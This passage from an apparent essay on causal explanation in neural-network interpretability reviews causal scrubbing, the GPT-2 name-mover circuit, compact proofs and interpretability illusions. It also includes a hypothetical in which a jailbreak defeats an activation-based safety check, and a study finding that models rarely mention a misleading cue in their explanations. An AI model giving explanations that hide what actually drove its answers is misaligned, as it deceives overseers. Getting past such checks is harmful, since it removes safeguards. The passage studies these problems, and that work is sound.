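With three numbers from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of inputs. If the engineer is right about L3, the score over all the pairs will be 100 per cent. If L3 has no effect on the output, the score will still be 6.7 per cent, because that is how often the first two numbers have the same sum in both inputs. A score therefore means little unless we compare it with the score for a unit that has no effect.

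Stanford AI Lab reports that a network can do its task perfectly and still have an imperfect score. For example, one unit might hold the sum of the first two numbers when that sum is small, while the network handles larger sums differently. Testing only the outputs would not reveal this, although the difference could matter on unfamiliar inputs.

A large network also has too many units, and combinations of units, to test them all. Researchers use quicker methods to pick out promising candidates, such as checking which activations predict the quantity they are interested in. If they try thousands of candidates and report the best, its score may be partly luck, so it is safer to test it again on new pairs. If they train the network themselves, they can train it to give the right answers after swaps as well as on ordinary inputs. This teaches the network to store the sum of the first two numbers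 in L3, so researchers don't have to search for it.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes agreement with a simple model as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation, because more than one simple model may fit the same network.

### Swaps that should make no difference

An interchange intervention usually changes the output, and researchers check whether it changes as predicted. Causal scrubbing starts with swaps that should leave the output unchanged. If L3 holds only the sum of the first two numbers, an engineer can run the network on (1, 2, 3) with L3 taken from a run on (3, 0, 8), and the output should still be 6, because the first two numbers sum to 3 in both inputs. If L3 actually held the sum of the last two numbers, the output would be 9.

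Her claim permits other swaps too. If L1 holds the third number, she may take its value from any input that ends in 3. If L2 plays no part, she may take its value from any input at all. Redwood Research works back from the output to the input, making as many permitted swaps as possible at once and choosing the replacement inputs at random. It then compares the network's average performance before and after the swaps. If performance gets much worse, the swaps have destroyed information the network was using, and the claim is wrong or incomplete.

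The researcher has to write the hypothesis as a diagram of the simple algorithm and list which part of the network matches each step. A computer can then work out which swaps are consistent with the hypothesis. This makes it harder to rescue a failed explanation by reinterpreting it, which is often possible with a verbal theory.

A very cautious hypothesis passes too easily. Someone who claims only that every detail of every activation may matter allows no swaps, so the network's performance can't fall. This is like claiming only that "Tiredness plays a part in how people behave at work". Redwood Research suggests starting with a broad hypothesis of this kind and gradually making it more specific, while checking how much performance falls at each step.

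One of its applications was to a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, split text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single symbols. Components called attention heads move information from one token's position to another's. A head attends to a token if it takes much of its information from that token's position.

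A string of brackets is balanced if it contains as many opening as closing brackets and never closes one that isn't open. "(()" fails the first condition. "())(" meets the first but fails the second, because its third bracket has nothing to close. Redwood Research tested the hypothesis that three heads pass the important information to the output. Under this hypothesis, two of them check that the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal and that the string starts with an opening one, the third checks that the string never closes too many, and an earlier head supplies the first two with the proportion of opening brackets. The researchers had formed this hypothesis using less systematic methods, then used causal scrubbing to check and refine it.

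The hypothesis implies, for instance, that the transformer should judge strings as well as before if we replace the third head's activation on "())(" with its activation on any other string that closes too many brackets.

Redwood Research acknowledges that the test can't rule out every false hypothesis. It checks only whether a unit treats the right inputs as alike. If one engineer says L3 holds the sum of the first two numbers and another says it holds 18 minus that sum, both claims permit the same swaps, so both will pass.

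### The circuit that finishes a sentence

The best-known attempt to explain a real language model in this way is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how OpenAI's GPT-2 small completes sentences about two people. One example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. A simple algorithm can find it by listing the names so far, removing any that occur twice, and outputting the one that is left.

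A language model gives each possible next token a score called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured performance by subtracting the logit of the wrong name from the logit of the right one. The average difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 sentences.

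The researchers concluded that a circuit of 26 attention heads, out of 144, was responsible for most of the model's performance on the task. They sorted the 26 heads into seven classes.

| Class of head | What it does |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Copies information about each token to the position after it |
| Duplicate token | Detects that "John" has appeared before, and where |
| Induction | Detects the same thing by a different route, using the previous token heads |
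| S-inhibition | Steers the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Name mover | Attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output |
| Negative name mover | Makes the name it attends to less likely |
| Backup name mover | Takes over if the name movers stop working |

Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a refined form of patching. Ordinary patching changes everything a head affects, so it can't show whether the head acts on the output directly or through other heads. In path patching, researchers replace a head's activation only along chosen routes. Wang and colleagues first looked for heads that directly affected the output, then for heads that affected those heads, and so on. They took the replacement activations from sentences with three different names in the same places, so that no name was repeated and there was no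 right answer.

They also tested what each class of head was doing. If the three name movers simply copy whatever they attend to, they should output any name they are given. The name was among a name mover's five top-scoring tokens in more than 95 per cent of trials, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

Another experiment tested whether the duplicate token and induction heads pass on *which* name is repeated or *where* it first occurred. Patching in activations from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position had little effect. Altering the position information instead reduced performance almost as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. These heads therefore seem to pass on a position in the sentence rather than a name, which nobody would have guessed from the model's answers.

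The most surprising result was that disabling all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent, because eight other heads took over. This is preemption, as with the office worker who had a dentist's appointment, because the name movers normally produce the answer but the network still produces it without them.

### Three tests for a circuit

A proposed circuit's ability to do the task isn't enough, as the backup heads show, so Wang and colleagues set three criteria. Let $M$ be the whole model, $C$ the circuit, and $F$ the average logit difference. They computed $F(C)$ by replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names (mean ablation).

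A circuit $C$ is faithful if it performs about as well as the whole model $M$, so that $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small, where $F$ measures performance. The model scored 3.56 and the circuit scored 0.46 less, so the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the model's performance.

A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task. Suppose a model contains two separate mechanisms, either of which would be enough. A circuit with only one of them is faithful, but if we disable that mechanism in both, the circuit will fail while the model carries on. The criterion is therefore that

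$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small for every set of heads $K$ that we might remove from the circuit. There are far too many sets to test them all. The difference was small when the researchers removed random sets or one whole class of heads. It was as large as 3.09 when they searched for the most damaging sets they could find. (That is also 87 per cent of 3.56, but in this case a large number is bad.) So the circuit fails the strictest version of the test.

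A circuit is minimal if it contains nothing superfluous. For every head, the researchers found a set of other heads such that removing the head after removing that set changed the logit difference by at least 1 per cent of its original value. That is a low bar, and they accept that some heads contribute little.

Without the second criterion, the researchers might have preferred a worse explanation. A simpler circuit, which left out the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the model's performance, making it more faithful than the full circuit. But it did much worse than the full circuit when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. When they searched for damaging sets, both circuits looked about equally incomplete.

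The explanation also led to a prediction about new sentences. If the model finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names occur twice. Adding a sentence in the middle, for example one saying that Mary had a good day, makes both names occur twice. With this change, the model rated the wrong name as more likely in 23.4 per cent of cases, compared with 0.7 per cent for the original sentences. When the added sentence mentioned John instead of Mary, the figure was only 0.4 per cent, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the increase.

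This is good evidence for the explanation, but it would be stronger if the prediction had been hard to make without the explanation. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing about the circuit. They also say they don't fully understand what happens inside the model when it processes the sentences, or what the layers other than attention contribute to the task.

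*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* later turned similar criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. In two of the circuits, removing a fifth of the connections made little difference to how well they matched the model. Researchers still use the sentences about Mary and John as a test case, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

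Later work has narrowed the explanation's scope. Sun and Toneva cite studies which found that GPT-2 medium uses the same circuit as GPT-2 small, while the Pythia family of models uses a different one. Their own method, which compares models without first working out the algorithm in each, also separated the two families fairly well. The claim that language models find the indirect object by removing the repeated name is therefore much broader than the 2022 experiments can support.

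### Explanations that support a proof

Experiments on a sample of inputs don't show what happens on the rest, but a proof would cover them all. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations of small transformers to prove that a network is right on at least a certain share of its inputs.

Researchers trained 151 transformers, each with a single attention head, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are $64^4$ possible inputs, or nearly 17 million, so a computer can try them all. This proves the network's accuracy but requires no understanding of how the network works, and it soon becomes impossible as the inputs get longer. Ten numbers instead of four would give more than a billion billion possible inputs.

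The explanation of how these networks work is that the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number that is one smaller, and copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. If the input contains 30 and 40, then 40 gets more than 200,000 times the weight of 30, so the network outputs 40.

An explanation can shorten the proof by letting one check cover many inputs. Gross and colleagues showed that, in a network with this structure, it is enough to check inputs that contain at most three different numbers. For (5, 9, 40, 12), they check the inputs that end in 12, have 40 as their largest number and otherwise contain either 5 or 9 but not both. If the network is right on all of those, it must also be right on (5, 9, 40, 12). Their shorter proofs also avoid checking every set of three, because the head's weights depend almost entirely on the size of each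 number.

| Type of proof | Calculations needed | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also use the explanation of the head's weights | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee gets weaker because a proof has to allow for the largest effect that the unexplained parts of the network could have. Suppose the part we understand puts the right answer 10 points ahead of its nearest rival. If we can show that the rest of the network never shifts the scores by more than 3 points, we have proved that the network gets the answer right. If we can show only that it never shifts them by more than 12, we have to count the input as a possible error, even if the real shift is always less than 1.

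A better explanation should therefore allow a shorter proof, a stronger guarantee or both. In one comparison, Gross and colleagues took into account that some of the quantities they were adding hardly vary in one respect. This raised the guarantee from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent with about the same amount of calculation. When they compared different networks using proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks in which their simplified description of the head's weights was more accurate. We would expect this if the guarantee measures how good the explanation is, although the relationship was fairly loose.

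Assuming the worst becomes a serious problem when there are many small unexplained effects. If a hundred effects each shift a score by 1 point up or down at random, they mostly cancel and typically leave a total shift of around 10. Without an explanation of why they cancel, a proof must allow for a shift of 100. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of the network separately, the worst possible combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If so, strict proof may be the wrong standard for large networks, and they suggest researchers might settle for arguments about what typically happens.

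*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a general way of grading explanations of networks on accuracy and simplicity, and cites two further papers that use the method. This is progress in defining the standard, but the 2024 results concern one-layer networks on a toy problem, and Gross and colleagues left larger models to future work.

A proof also needs an exact statement of what counts as a correct output. This is easy to write when the task is to find the largest of four numbers. But nobody has a formula for whether a request is harmful, so claims about why a model refused a request have to rely on experiments.

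### Three levels of claim about refusal

Experiments on networks can answer different questions, and researchers don't always report the one their experiment answered. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about networks into three levels taken from Pearl, using refusal as an example.

| Level | Question | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go with refusing? | We can predict refusals from these activations |
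| Intervention | Does changing these activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing them affects refusals under the conditions tested |
| Counterfactual | The model complied with this harmful request. Would it have refused if these activations had been different? | The change would have caused a refusal in this particular case |

Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at the next. Suppose a simple program can predict from a model's activations whether the model will refuse. Those activations may not cause the refusal, just as L3 could track a sum that never reached the output. In the notation for seeing and setting a value, the program shows that $p(\text{refusal} \mid h)$ varies with the activations $h$, but the claim that they cause refusals is about $p(\text{refusal} \mid \text{do}(h))$.

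Researchers can test the causal claim by steering the activations in a chosen direction. If the model then refuses more often, they have found a way to control refusals on the kinds of prompt they tried. They haven't shown that they have found the model's only refusal mechanism, since it may have others, as GPT-2 small had its backup heads. They also don't know whether the effect will hold for a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round the model's refusals.

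In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of each claim with the method behind it. They judged that 53.5 per cent of the 185 claims could suggest a higher level than the method supports. A typical example is a paper that uses patching to show that some heads affect a behaviour and then calls them "the circuit" for it. The figure falls to 47 per cent if such conventional phrases don't count.

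These numbers are rough, because language models did the coding and agreed with each other only moderately. The levels also aren't always easy to apply. Joshi and colleagues list causal scrubbing as a counterfactual method in their coding guide but cite it elsewhere as an interventional one. They also stress that the experiment behind an ambitiously worded claim may be sound. Many researchers write that a model "encodes" something when they mean only that they can read it off the activations.

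Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims the hardest to support, because patching isn't enough without a model of what stays the same in the imagined case. This seems too pessimistic for some questions. If a model complied with a harmful request, an engineer can rerun it on the same request with the same random choices, change one activation, and see whether it refuses. The network's code determines what else stays the same, so she has the answer for that activation and request.

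But people who ask why the model complied usually want to know things like whether it would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. The engineer can't find that out by rerunning the model until she knows which change to its activations would amount to recognising harm. If her change also made the model more suspicious of every request, a refusal wouldn't show that recognising the harm would have been enough to make it refuse.

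## Do causal explanations of neural networks pass these tests?

Engineers can record every number that a neural network computes, change any of them, and run the network again. Psychologists can do none of this with a person, so we might expect causal explanations of networks to be much more precise than those of people. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how much this kind of access reveals about a machine that engineers already understood.

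### The Donkey Kong transistor

The machine was the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. Jonas and Kording used a simulation of the chip that could run three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) and showed the state of its 3,510 transistors at every moment. They treated the games as the chip's behaviours and studied the chip as neuroscientists study a brain.

Neuroscientists often learn what part of a brain does by seeing what an animal can no longer do without it. Jonas and Kording applied this method to the chip, removing transistors one at a time and checking whether each of the three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. A few hundred more stopped only one or two games, so some transistors seemed to be specific to Donkey Kong and others to Space Invaders.

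The causal claims behind this finding are true and exact. Donkey Kong doesn't start without a certain transistor, and anyone with the simulation can check this. But Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading", because transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that aren't specific to any game. Suppose that, of the three games tested, only Donkey Kong performs a certain kind of subtraction when it starts. A transistor in the subtraction circuit will seem specific to Donkey Kong until somebody tests a fourth game that does the same subtraction.

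An electrical engineer would explain that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, carries it out on numbers in small stores called registers, and then fetches the next one. This explanation applies even to programs nobody has written yet, whereas the list of removals covers three games. In Woodward's terms, both describe causal relations, but those in the engineer's explanation are invariant over a far wider range of conditions.

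Other methods from neuroscience did no better. One analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, although they are all physically the same type. Jonas and Kording thought they would have learned more from removing transistors if they could have made the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the gap as one between causal relevance and causal role. A part is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour, and its causal role is what it does to produce that behaviour. To establish a role, researchers have to name the operation they think the part performs and find a prediction that rival accounts don't share. The engineer with the adding network did this when she chose a swap that would give a different result if her claim about L3 were true than if a rival claim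 were.

### Parts that make up for missing ones

Removing a part of a network can also be misleading because other parts may compensate, as the backup heads did in GPT-2 small. Researchers call this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), cited by Hu and colleagues, found that when a head is removed, later parts of the network often make up for some of the loss, and that the amount varies from one input to another.

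Suppose that a head normally adds 3 points to the score of the right answer, and that a later head adds 2 extra points whenever the first is missing. Removing the first head then lowers the score by only 1 point. How important the head is therefore depends on whether we want to explain how the model produced its answer, which requires the head's direct contribution of 3 points, or plan to delete the head, in which case the 1-point drop is the relevant measure.

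An experiment can also exaggerate what a part contributes. Briefly silencing a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's singing at once, but if the region is permanently destroyed, the bird sings badly for a while and then recovers. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disrupts the circuits that receive signals from the region, so the immediate effect doesn't measure what the region itself does.

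Combining several interventions can resolve such puzzles. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons on both sides of its brain show a pattern of activity that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to that pattern. When they silenced both sides, the pattern did not return before the mouse had to move. This suggests that either side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing one side alone could not have shown.

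Combinations are easy to test in a network, but there are a great many of them. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and nearly half a million groups of three. Researchers therefore have to guess which combinations matter, and they could easily miss a backup that appears only when four particular heads are removed.

### A patch that works by an unused route

Activation patching avoids some of the problems of removal because it replaces an activation with one from another run. But Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 of an "interpretability illusion", in which a patch changes the output through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

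The illusion can arise when researchers patch a direction, which is a weighted combination of several activations. In a simplified example, unit P is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, but the rest of the network doesn't use it. Unit Q is 0 for every ordinary request, but the model would refuse if Q were 1. The model's ordinary refusals come from unit R, which the engineer hasn't found.

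She patches the direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, which gives P and Q equal weight. For a harmless request $(P, Q)$ is $(-1, 0)$, and for the harmful request that supplies the new value it is $(1, 0)$. The patch changes the activations for the harmless request to

$$(-1, 0) + \big[(1, 0)\cdot v - (-1, 0)\cdot v\big]\,v = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

Q is now 1, so the model refuses.

| What she patches into the harmless request | P | Q | What the model does |
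|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | 0 | Complies |
| P alone | 1 | 0 | Complies |
| Q alone | −1 | 0 | Complies |
| The direction that combines them | 0 | 1 | Refuses |

She would be wrong to conclude that this direction is how the model recognises harm, because Q is 0 whenever the model refuses an ordinary request. The patch produced a state that no ordinary request produces. Patching P and Q separately exposes the illusion here, but a direction in a real network may combine thousands of activations, and she wouldn't know how to divide them up.

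In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues defended a method that finds such directions by training. One of their arguments, as described in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), was that the method's explanations still allow researchers to predict and control what a model does. The engineer's direction allows both, since its value is higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones, and changing it can make the model refuse. This argument is a good defence of the direction as a tool, but it doesn't support the claim that the model normally refuses *because of* what the direction holds.

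### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

Even if every patch worked through the network's normal pathways, the results might fit more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues tested this on networks small enough for a computer to check the possible explanations one by one.

One network computed XOR, a function of two inputs that is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Many algorithms can compute it. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then combines the answers. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either is true. These two algorithms always give the same output, but they go through different steps.

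The network had two hidden layers of three units each. The researchers found 85 circuits that gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed. For each circuit, they then listed the logical steps its units could be carrying out. They found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

They also worked in the reverse order, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of units that matched the steps. A group counted as a match only if it responded to every interchange intervention as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

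Larger networks had more explanations. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out.

Some of these numbers are less alarming than they look. The circuit search required only correct outputs and didn't apply the completeness test that researchers used on GPT-2 small. Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. But if one layer computes a value and the next passes it on unchanged, the value is in both places, so both explanations can be correct.

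The perfect scores for two different algorithms are harder to explain away. They may be partly due to XOR having only four possible inputs. Apart from the noise that the researchers added, these give 16 ordered pairs for swapping, compared with a million for the network that adds three numbers. A richer task gives researchers more chances to find a swap for which two algorithms give different results. Consistent with this, networks that had to compute several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions.

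Making the network larger doesn't seem to be enough to solve the problem. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers contained 3,209 circuits that worked. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may behave differently, but think it is up to others to show why the problem should disappear.

### When any network fits any algorithm

An interchange test depends on how researchers translate between the network and the algorithm. The simplest translation says that one unit holds one quantity, as L3 was supposed to hold a sum. Researchers who think that a quantity is spread across many units use a more flexible translation, written $\phi$. They apply $\phi$ to the activations $h$, swap part of the result to get $z'$, and translate back:

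$$h' = \phi^{-1}(z')$$

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the translation $\phi$ can be any reversible function, then any network matches any algorithm perfectly, under fairly weak assumptions such as that different inputs produce different activations. Because the activations differ, a complicated enough $\phi$ can work out from them what the input was. It can then carry out the algorithm itself and choose activations that will produce the required output, so the algorithm is in $\phi$ rather than in the network.

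This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested untrained language models from the Pythia family, whose weights were still random, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. With a flexible translation, the models scored 100 per cent on the interchange test for an algorithm that finds the right name, even though they couldn't do the task. So when the translation is this flexible, a perfect score on the test is no evidence that a trained network uses the algorithm.

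Researchers can avoid the problem by allowing only linear translations, which only form weighted sums of activations. Most researchers do this, because they think networks store information along directions. But Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks store some information in other ways, and a linear translation could miss it. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma, since researchers have no agreed way to decide how complicated a translation may be.

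Another of their results suggests a partial solution. As the Pythia models were trained, simpler translations became enough for a perfect score. Training therefore changed something the tests could detect, even though the most flexible translation scored perfectly from the start. Researchers could run the same search on an untrained copy of their network and report both scores, which would show how much of the match the translation could produce by itself.

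### The direction fitted to scrambled labels

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, used this kind of comparison to ask whether a model explaining its own answer uses the information that led to the answer or makes up a plausible story.

One experiment tested whether models mention a known cause of their answers when they explain them. Each model answered 2,116 multiple-choice questions with and without a cue. The cue was a sentence before the question saying that an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. In the three main models, the cue raised the rate at which they chose the named option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When the models explained their answers, they rarely mentioned the expert.

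| Model | Rise in choosing the named wrong option | Explanations that mention the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (added later) | 29.7 points | 1.37% |

A model that doesn't mention the cue might still be using it to produce the explanation. Eftekharizadeh therefore looked inside the models for three kinds of evidence that researchers commonly offer, and gave each its own control.

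He first asked whether a few components accounted for most of the cue's effect. They did when Qwen3-1.7B was choosing an answer. In an early experiment with a different cue, 24 of the model's 476 components recovered 91 per cent of the effect, nearly three times as much as similar components picked at random. When the model was explaining its answer, however, the result was too weak to pass the checks he had set.

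He then patched activations from the answering run into the explaining run, which changed the model's next-word probabilities by 0.194 on his scale. The change was almost as large, 0.189, when the activations came from a run whose cue named a different option, so its size is not good evidence that the patch carried information about the cue. After he corrected a fault that had put activations in the wrong positions, he could detect no difference between the two cues.

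His main test looked for a direction in the activations that showed which option the cue had named. This worked very well in all three models, and the fitted directions accounted for 94 to 97 per cent of the variation between cues in questions that he had left out of the fitting. He then erased the part of the activations $h$ that lay along the direction $v$:

$$h \;\to\; h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

If the explanation depends on that information, erasing it should shift the model's next word towards what it would be under a different cue. The shift was largest in Llama-3.2-3B, at about 0.28 per cent of the effect of changing the cue itself. This tiny shift was unlikely to be due to chance, and it was reliably larger than the effect of erasing a random direction chosen to suit the model's usual activations. Many researchers would have reported from this result alone that the explanation uses the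 cue.

As a control, Eftekharizadeh also shuffled the option letters separately for each question, so that the labels no longer showed which option the cue had named, and fitted a direction to them in the same way. Erasing this direction reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. He had decided in advance that a control must reproduce less than half of the effect, even after allowing for uncertainty, so the result failed this test.

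The scrambled direction is a control that shares the side effects of the real direction but leaves out the thing being tested. Psychologists would need a similar control to test ego depletion, a task that is just as frustrating but needs no self-control. The match isn't perfect, because scrambling created about four times as many different pairs of options for the procedure to fit. But both directions produced edits of about the same size, so bigger edits don't explain why the control did so well.

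The other two main models failed for different reasons. Erasing the direction had no detectable effect in Qwen3-1.7B. In Qwen3-8B, replacing the information with its value under another cue had a detectable effect, but it was only about 0.01 per cent as large as the effect of changing the cue, and it didn't pass the comparison with the controls.

Eftekharizadeh later tested Llama-3.2-1B under the same rules, and it passed on one measure. Replacing the information about the cue had about 0.05 per cent of the effect of changing the cue, and the scrambled direction reproduced only 16 to 23 per cent of that smaller effect. Erasing the information had no clear effect. He doubts that the pass shows what it seems to, because the real direction changed the activations about three times as much as the scrambled direction and twelve times as much as the random one. Changing the cue also changed whether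 the expert agreed with the answer the model had to explain, and the experiment can't separate the effect of agreement from that of the identity of the option.

This model also shows that the presence of information may mean little. The cue affected its answers less than half as much as it affected those of Llama-3.2-3B, yet a direction was almost equally good in both models at identifying the option the cue had named.

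The experiments don't show that models ignore the cue when they explain themselves. Even the strongest edit had less than a three-hundredth of the effect of changing the cue in the prompt, so nearly all of that effect must reach the output through paths that the edit didn't change. Eftekharizadeh edited a single position in the text, and chose the layer where the cue was easiest to read, which may not be where the model uses it. He concludes only that his tests didn't establish that the explanations depend on the cue. The four models are also small by 2026 standards, and a bias learned in training might work differently from a sentence in the prompt.

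### Do researchers state what they assume?

Each of these problems arises from an assumption, for instance that no backup takes over, that a patch uses the normal pathway or that the network stores information along directions. If the assumption fails, the experiment does not identify the cause. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) argues that researchers should state such assumptions, as economists generally do.

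One review of ten well-known papers on how neural networks work found that none had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions and four stated none. Five papers used a good score on some measure of fit in place of an argument that the proposed cause was the right one, and three others partly did so. The remaining two, which treated fit and whether the cause was right as separate questions, were both about how such measures fail.

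Lin and Liu then extended the audit to 30 papers with two coders, and again report that none had such a section. But the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract and basic details such as the venue and year, so the result shows only that the abstracts don't mention one. The coders often disagreed, and the number of papers that used a score in place of an argument was 19 or 26, depending on how the researchers settled the disagreements.

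The audit's accounts of individual papers also need checking against the papers. It criticises the study of GPT-2 small, which it dates to 2023, for not engaging with an objection from a paper it dates to 2024. The audit mentions ten attention heads, but the published circuit has 26. It also records no test that could have shown the study's claims to be false, but the study tested whether its circuit was complete and reported that the circuit failed the strictest version of that test.

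Lin and Liu recommend that researchers say whether a claim is causal, list what it assumes, test at least one assumption and explain what would follow if it were false. This recommendation doesn't depend on the numbers. They recognise the risk that researchers will paste in a standard paragraph, but a specific statement could still be useful. For example, sparse autoencoders are a popular tool for breaking activations down into "features", and researchers who say a feature causes something usually assume that it is a natural unit of the network. Lin and Liu cite a 2025 study that compared autoencoders of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the larger one's features were missing from the smaller one. If earlier researchers had stated this assumption, someone might have tested it sooner.

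### Is it enough that an explanation works?

Some researchers think these worries about the true explanation are misplaced. In 2025, supporters of pragmatic interpretability proposed that researchers aim for measurable results instead of trying to understand or explain a model's behaviour from its internals. They can point to researchers who have used concepts from inside a chess program to improve the play of grandmasters, and who have made language models refuse requests by steering them. A company may not care whether 45,000 explanations fit a model if its method catches more harmful requests than other methods do.

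The pragmatic view also has the advantage of allowing precise claims. Anyone with the test set can check a claim such as "This filter catches 95 per cent of the harmful requests in our test set".

Joshi and colleagues don't reject this approach, but they argue that causal reasoning is still needed to judge when success on a test will carry over to other conditions. They cite cases where it didn't. In some, researchers could read a concept accurately from a model's activations, but steering along the same direction didn't reliably change the model's behaviour. In others, removing a circuit suppressed a behaviour on the test prompts but not on different ones.

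The engineer's direction through P and Q shows how this can happen. Suppose her company uses it as a safety check, assuming the model will refuse whenever the direction has a high value. The check works in testing, because P is 1 for every harmful request and R makes the model refuse all of them. Then someone finds a jailbreak that disables R. P is still 1, so the check still predicts a refusal, but the model complies.

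More testing on ordinary requests wouldn't have revealed the danger. The company needed to know that refusals came from R, the kind of knowledge pragmatists propose to do without. Including more jailbreaks in the tests, as pragmatists might suggest, would help with jailbreaks somebody has thought of, but the company can also use a correct causal explanation to anticipate ones nobody has tried.

### Which differences between explanations matter?

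Researchers may not need a unique explanation to answer a causal question. Joshi and colleagues call a set of explanations an equivalence class if the available experiments can't distinguish them. In their example, looking at two iron filings and weighing them won't reveal that only one is magnetised, but testing them with a magnet will. A causal question still has a definite answer if every explanation in the class gives the same answer.

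The two algorithms that fitted the XOR network perfectly both output 0 when both inputs are 1, but only one of them includes a step that checks whether both inputs are 1. The experiments therefore establish what the network outputs, but not whether it performs that check. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists accept something similar, since the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

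Sun and Toneva propose that two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To apply this to two networks, they make variants of each by altering parts that don't affect the behaviour, and compare the activations. If a network's own variants are no more like it than the other network is, the two probably work in the same way. Their congruity score runs from 0, when the networks are easy to tell apart, to 1, when they are indistinguishable.

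They tested the method on networks they had built themselves, so they already knew how each one worked. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained every number from 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms for it, four that sorted the list and two that looked for repeated numbers, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between networks that sorted and networks that looked for repeats, so the score also reflected how different two algorithms were.

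Sun and Toneva then compared language models on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Congruity averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and only 0.13 between the two families, whose circuits differ. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and they don't know why.

The method still relies on some of the assumptions it might help to test. To make the variants of a language model, researchers must already know which parts lie outside its circuit, but Méloux and colleagues found that even a tiny network can have dozens of working circuits. The comparison of activations is also linear, so it could miss information stored nonlinearly. A high score shows that two models work alike, but not how either works. It could save an engineer from studying a large model from scratch, but only if somebody already had a good explanation of a smaller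 one.

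## Can a model's behaviour be explained by its beliefs, goals or emotions?

Most people explain what a model did by saying that it thought the question was a trick, wanted to finish its task, or panicked, rather than by describing its attention heads or activations. Such explanations are easy to understand and often lead to correct predictions. It is less clear what people are claiming about the model when they give them, or how anyone could find out whether those claims are true.

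### The program that brought its queen out early

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance, and defended it in a 1987 book of that name. We treat something as a rational agent and work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. We then predict that it will do what makes sense if it has those beliefs and wants. By assuming that a chess computer "wants" to win, someone playing against it can predict that it will capture her undefended queen, without understanding its electronics or seeing its code.

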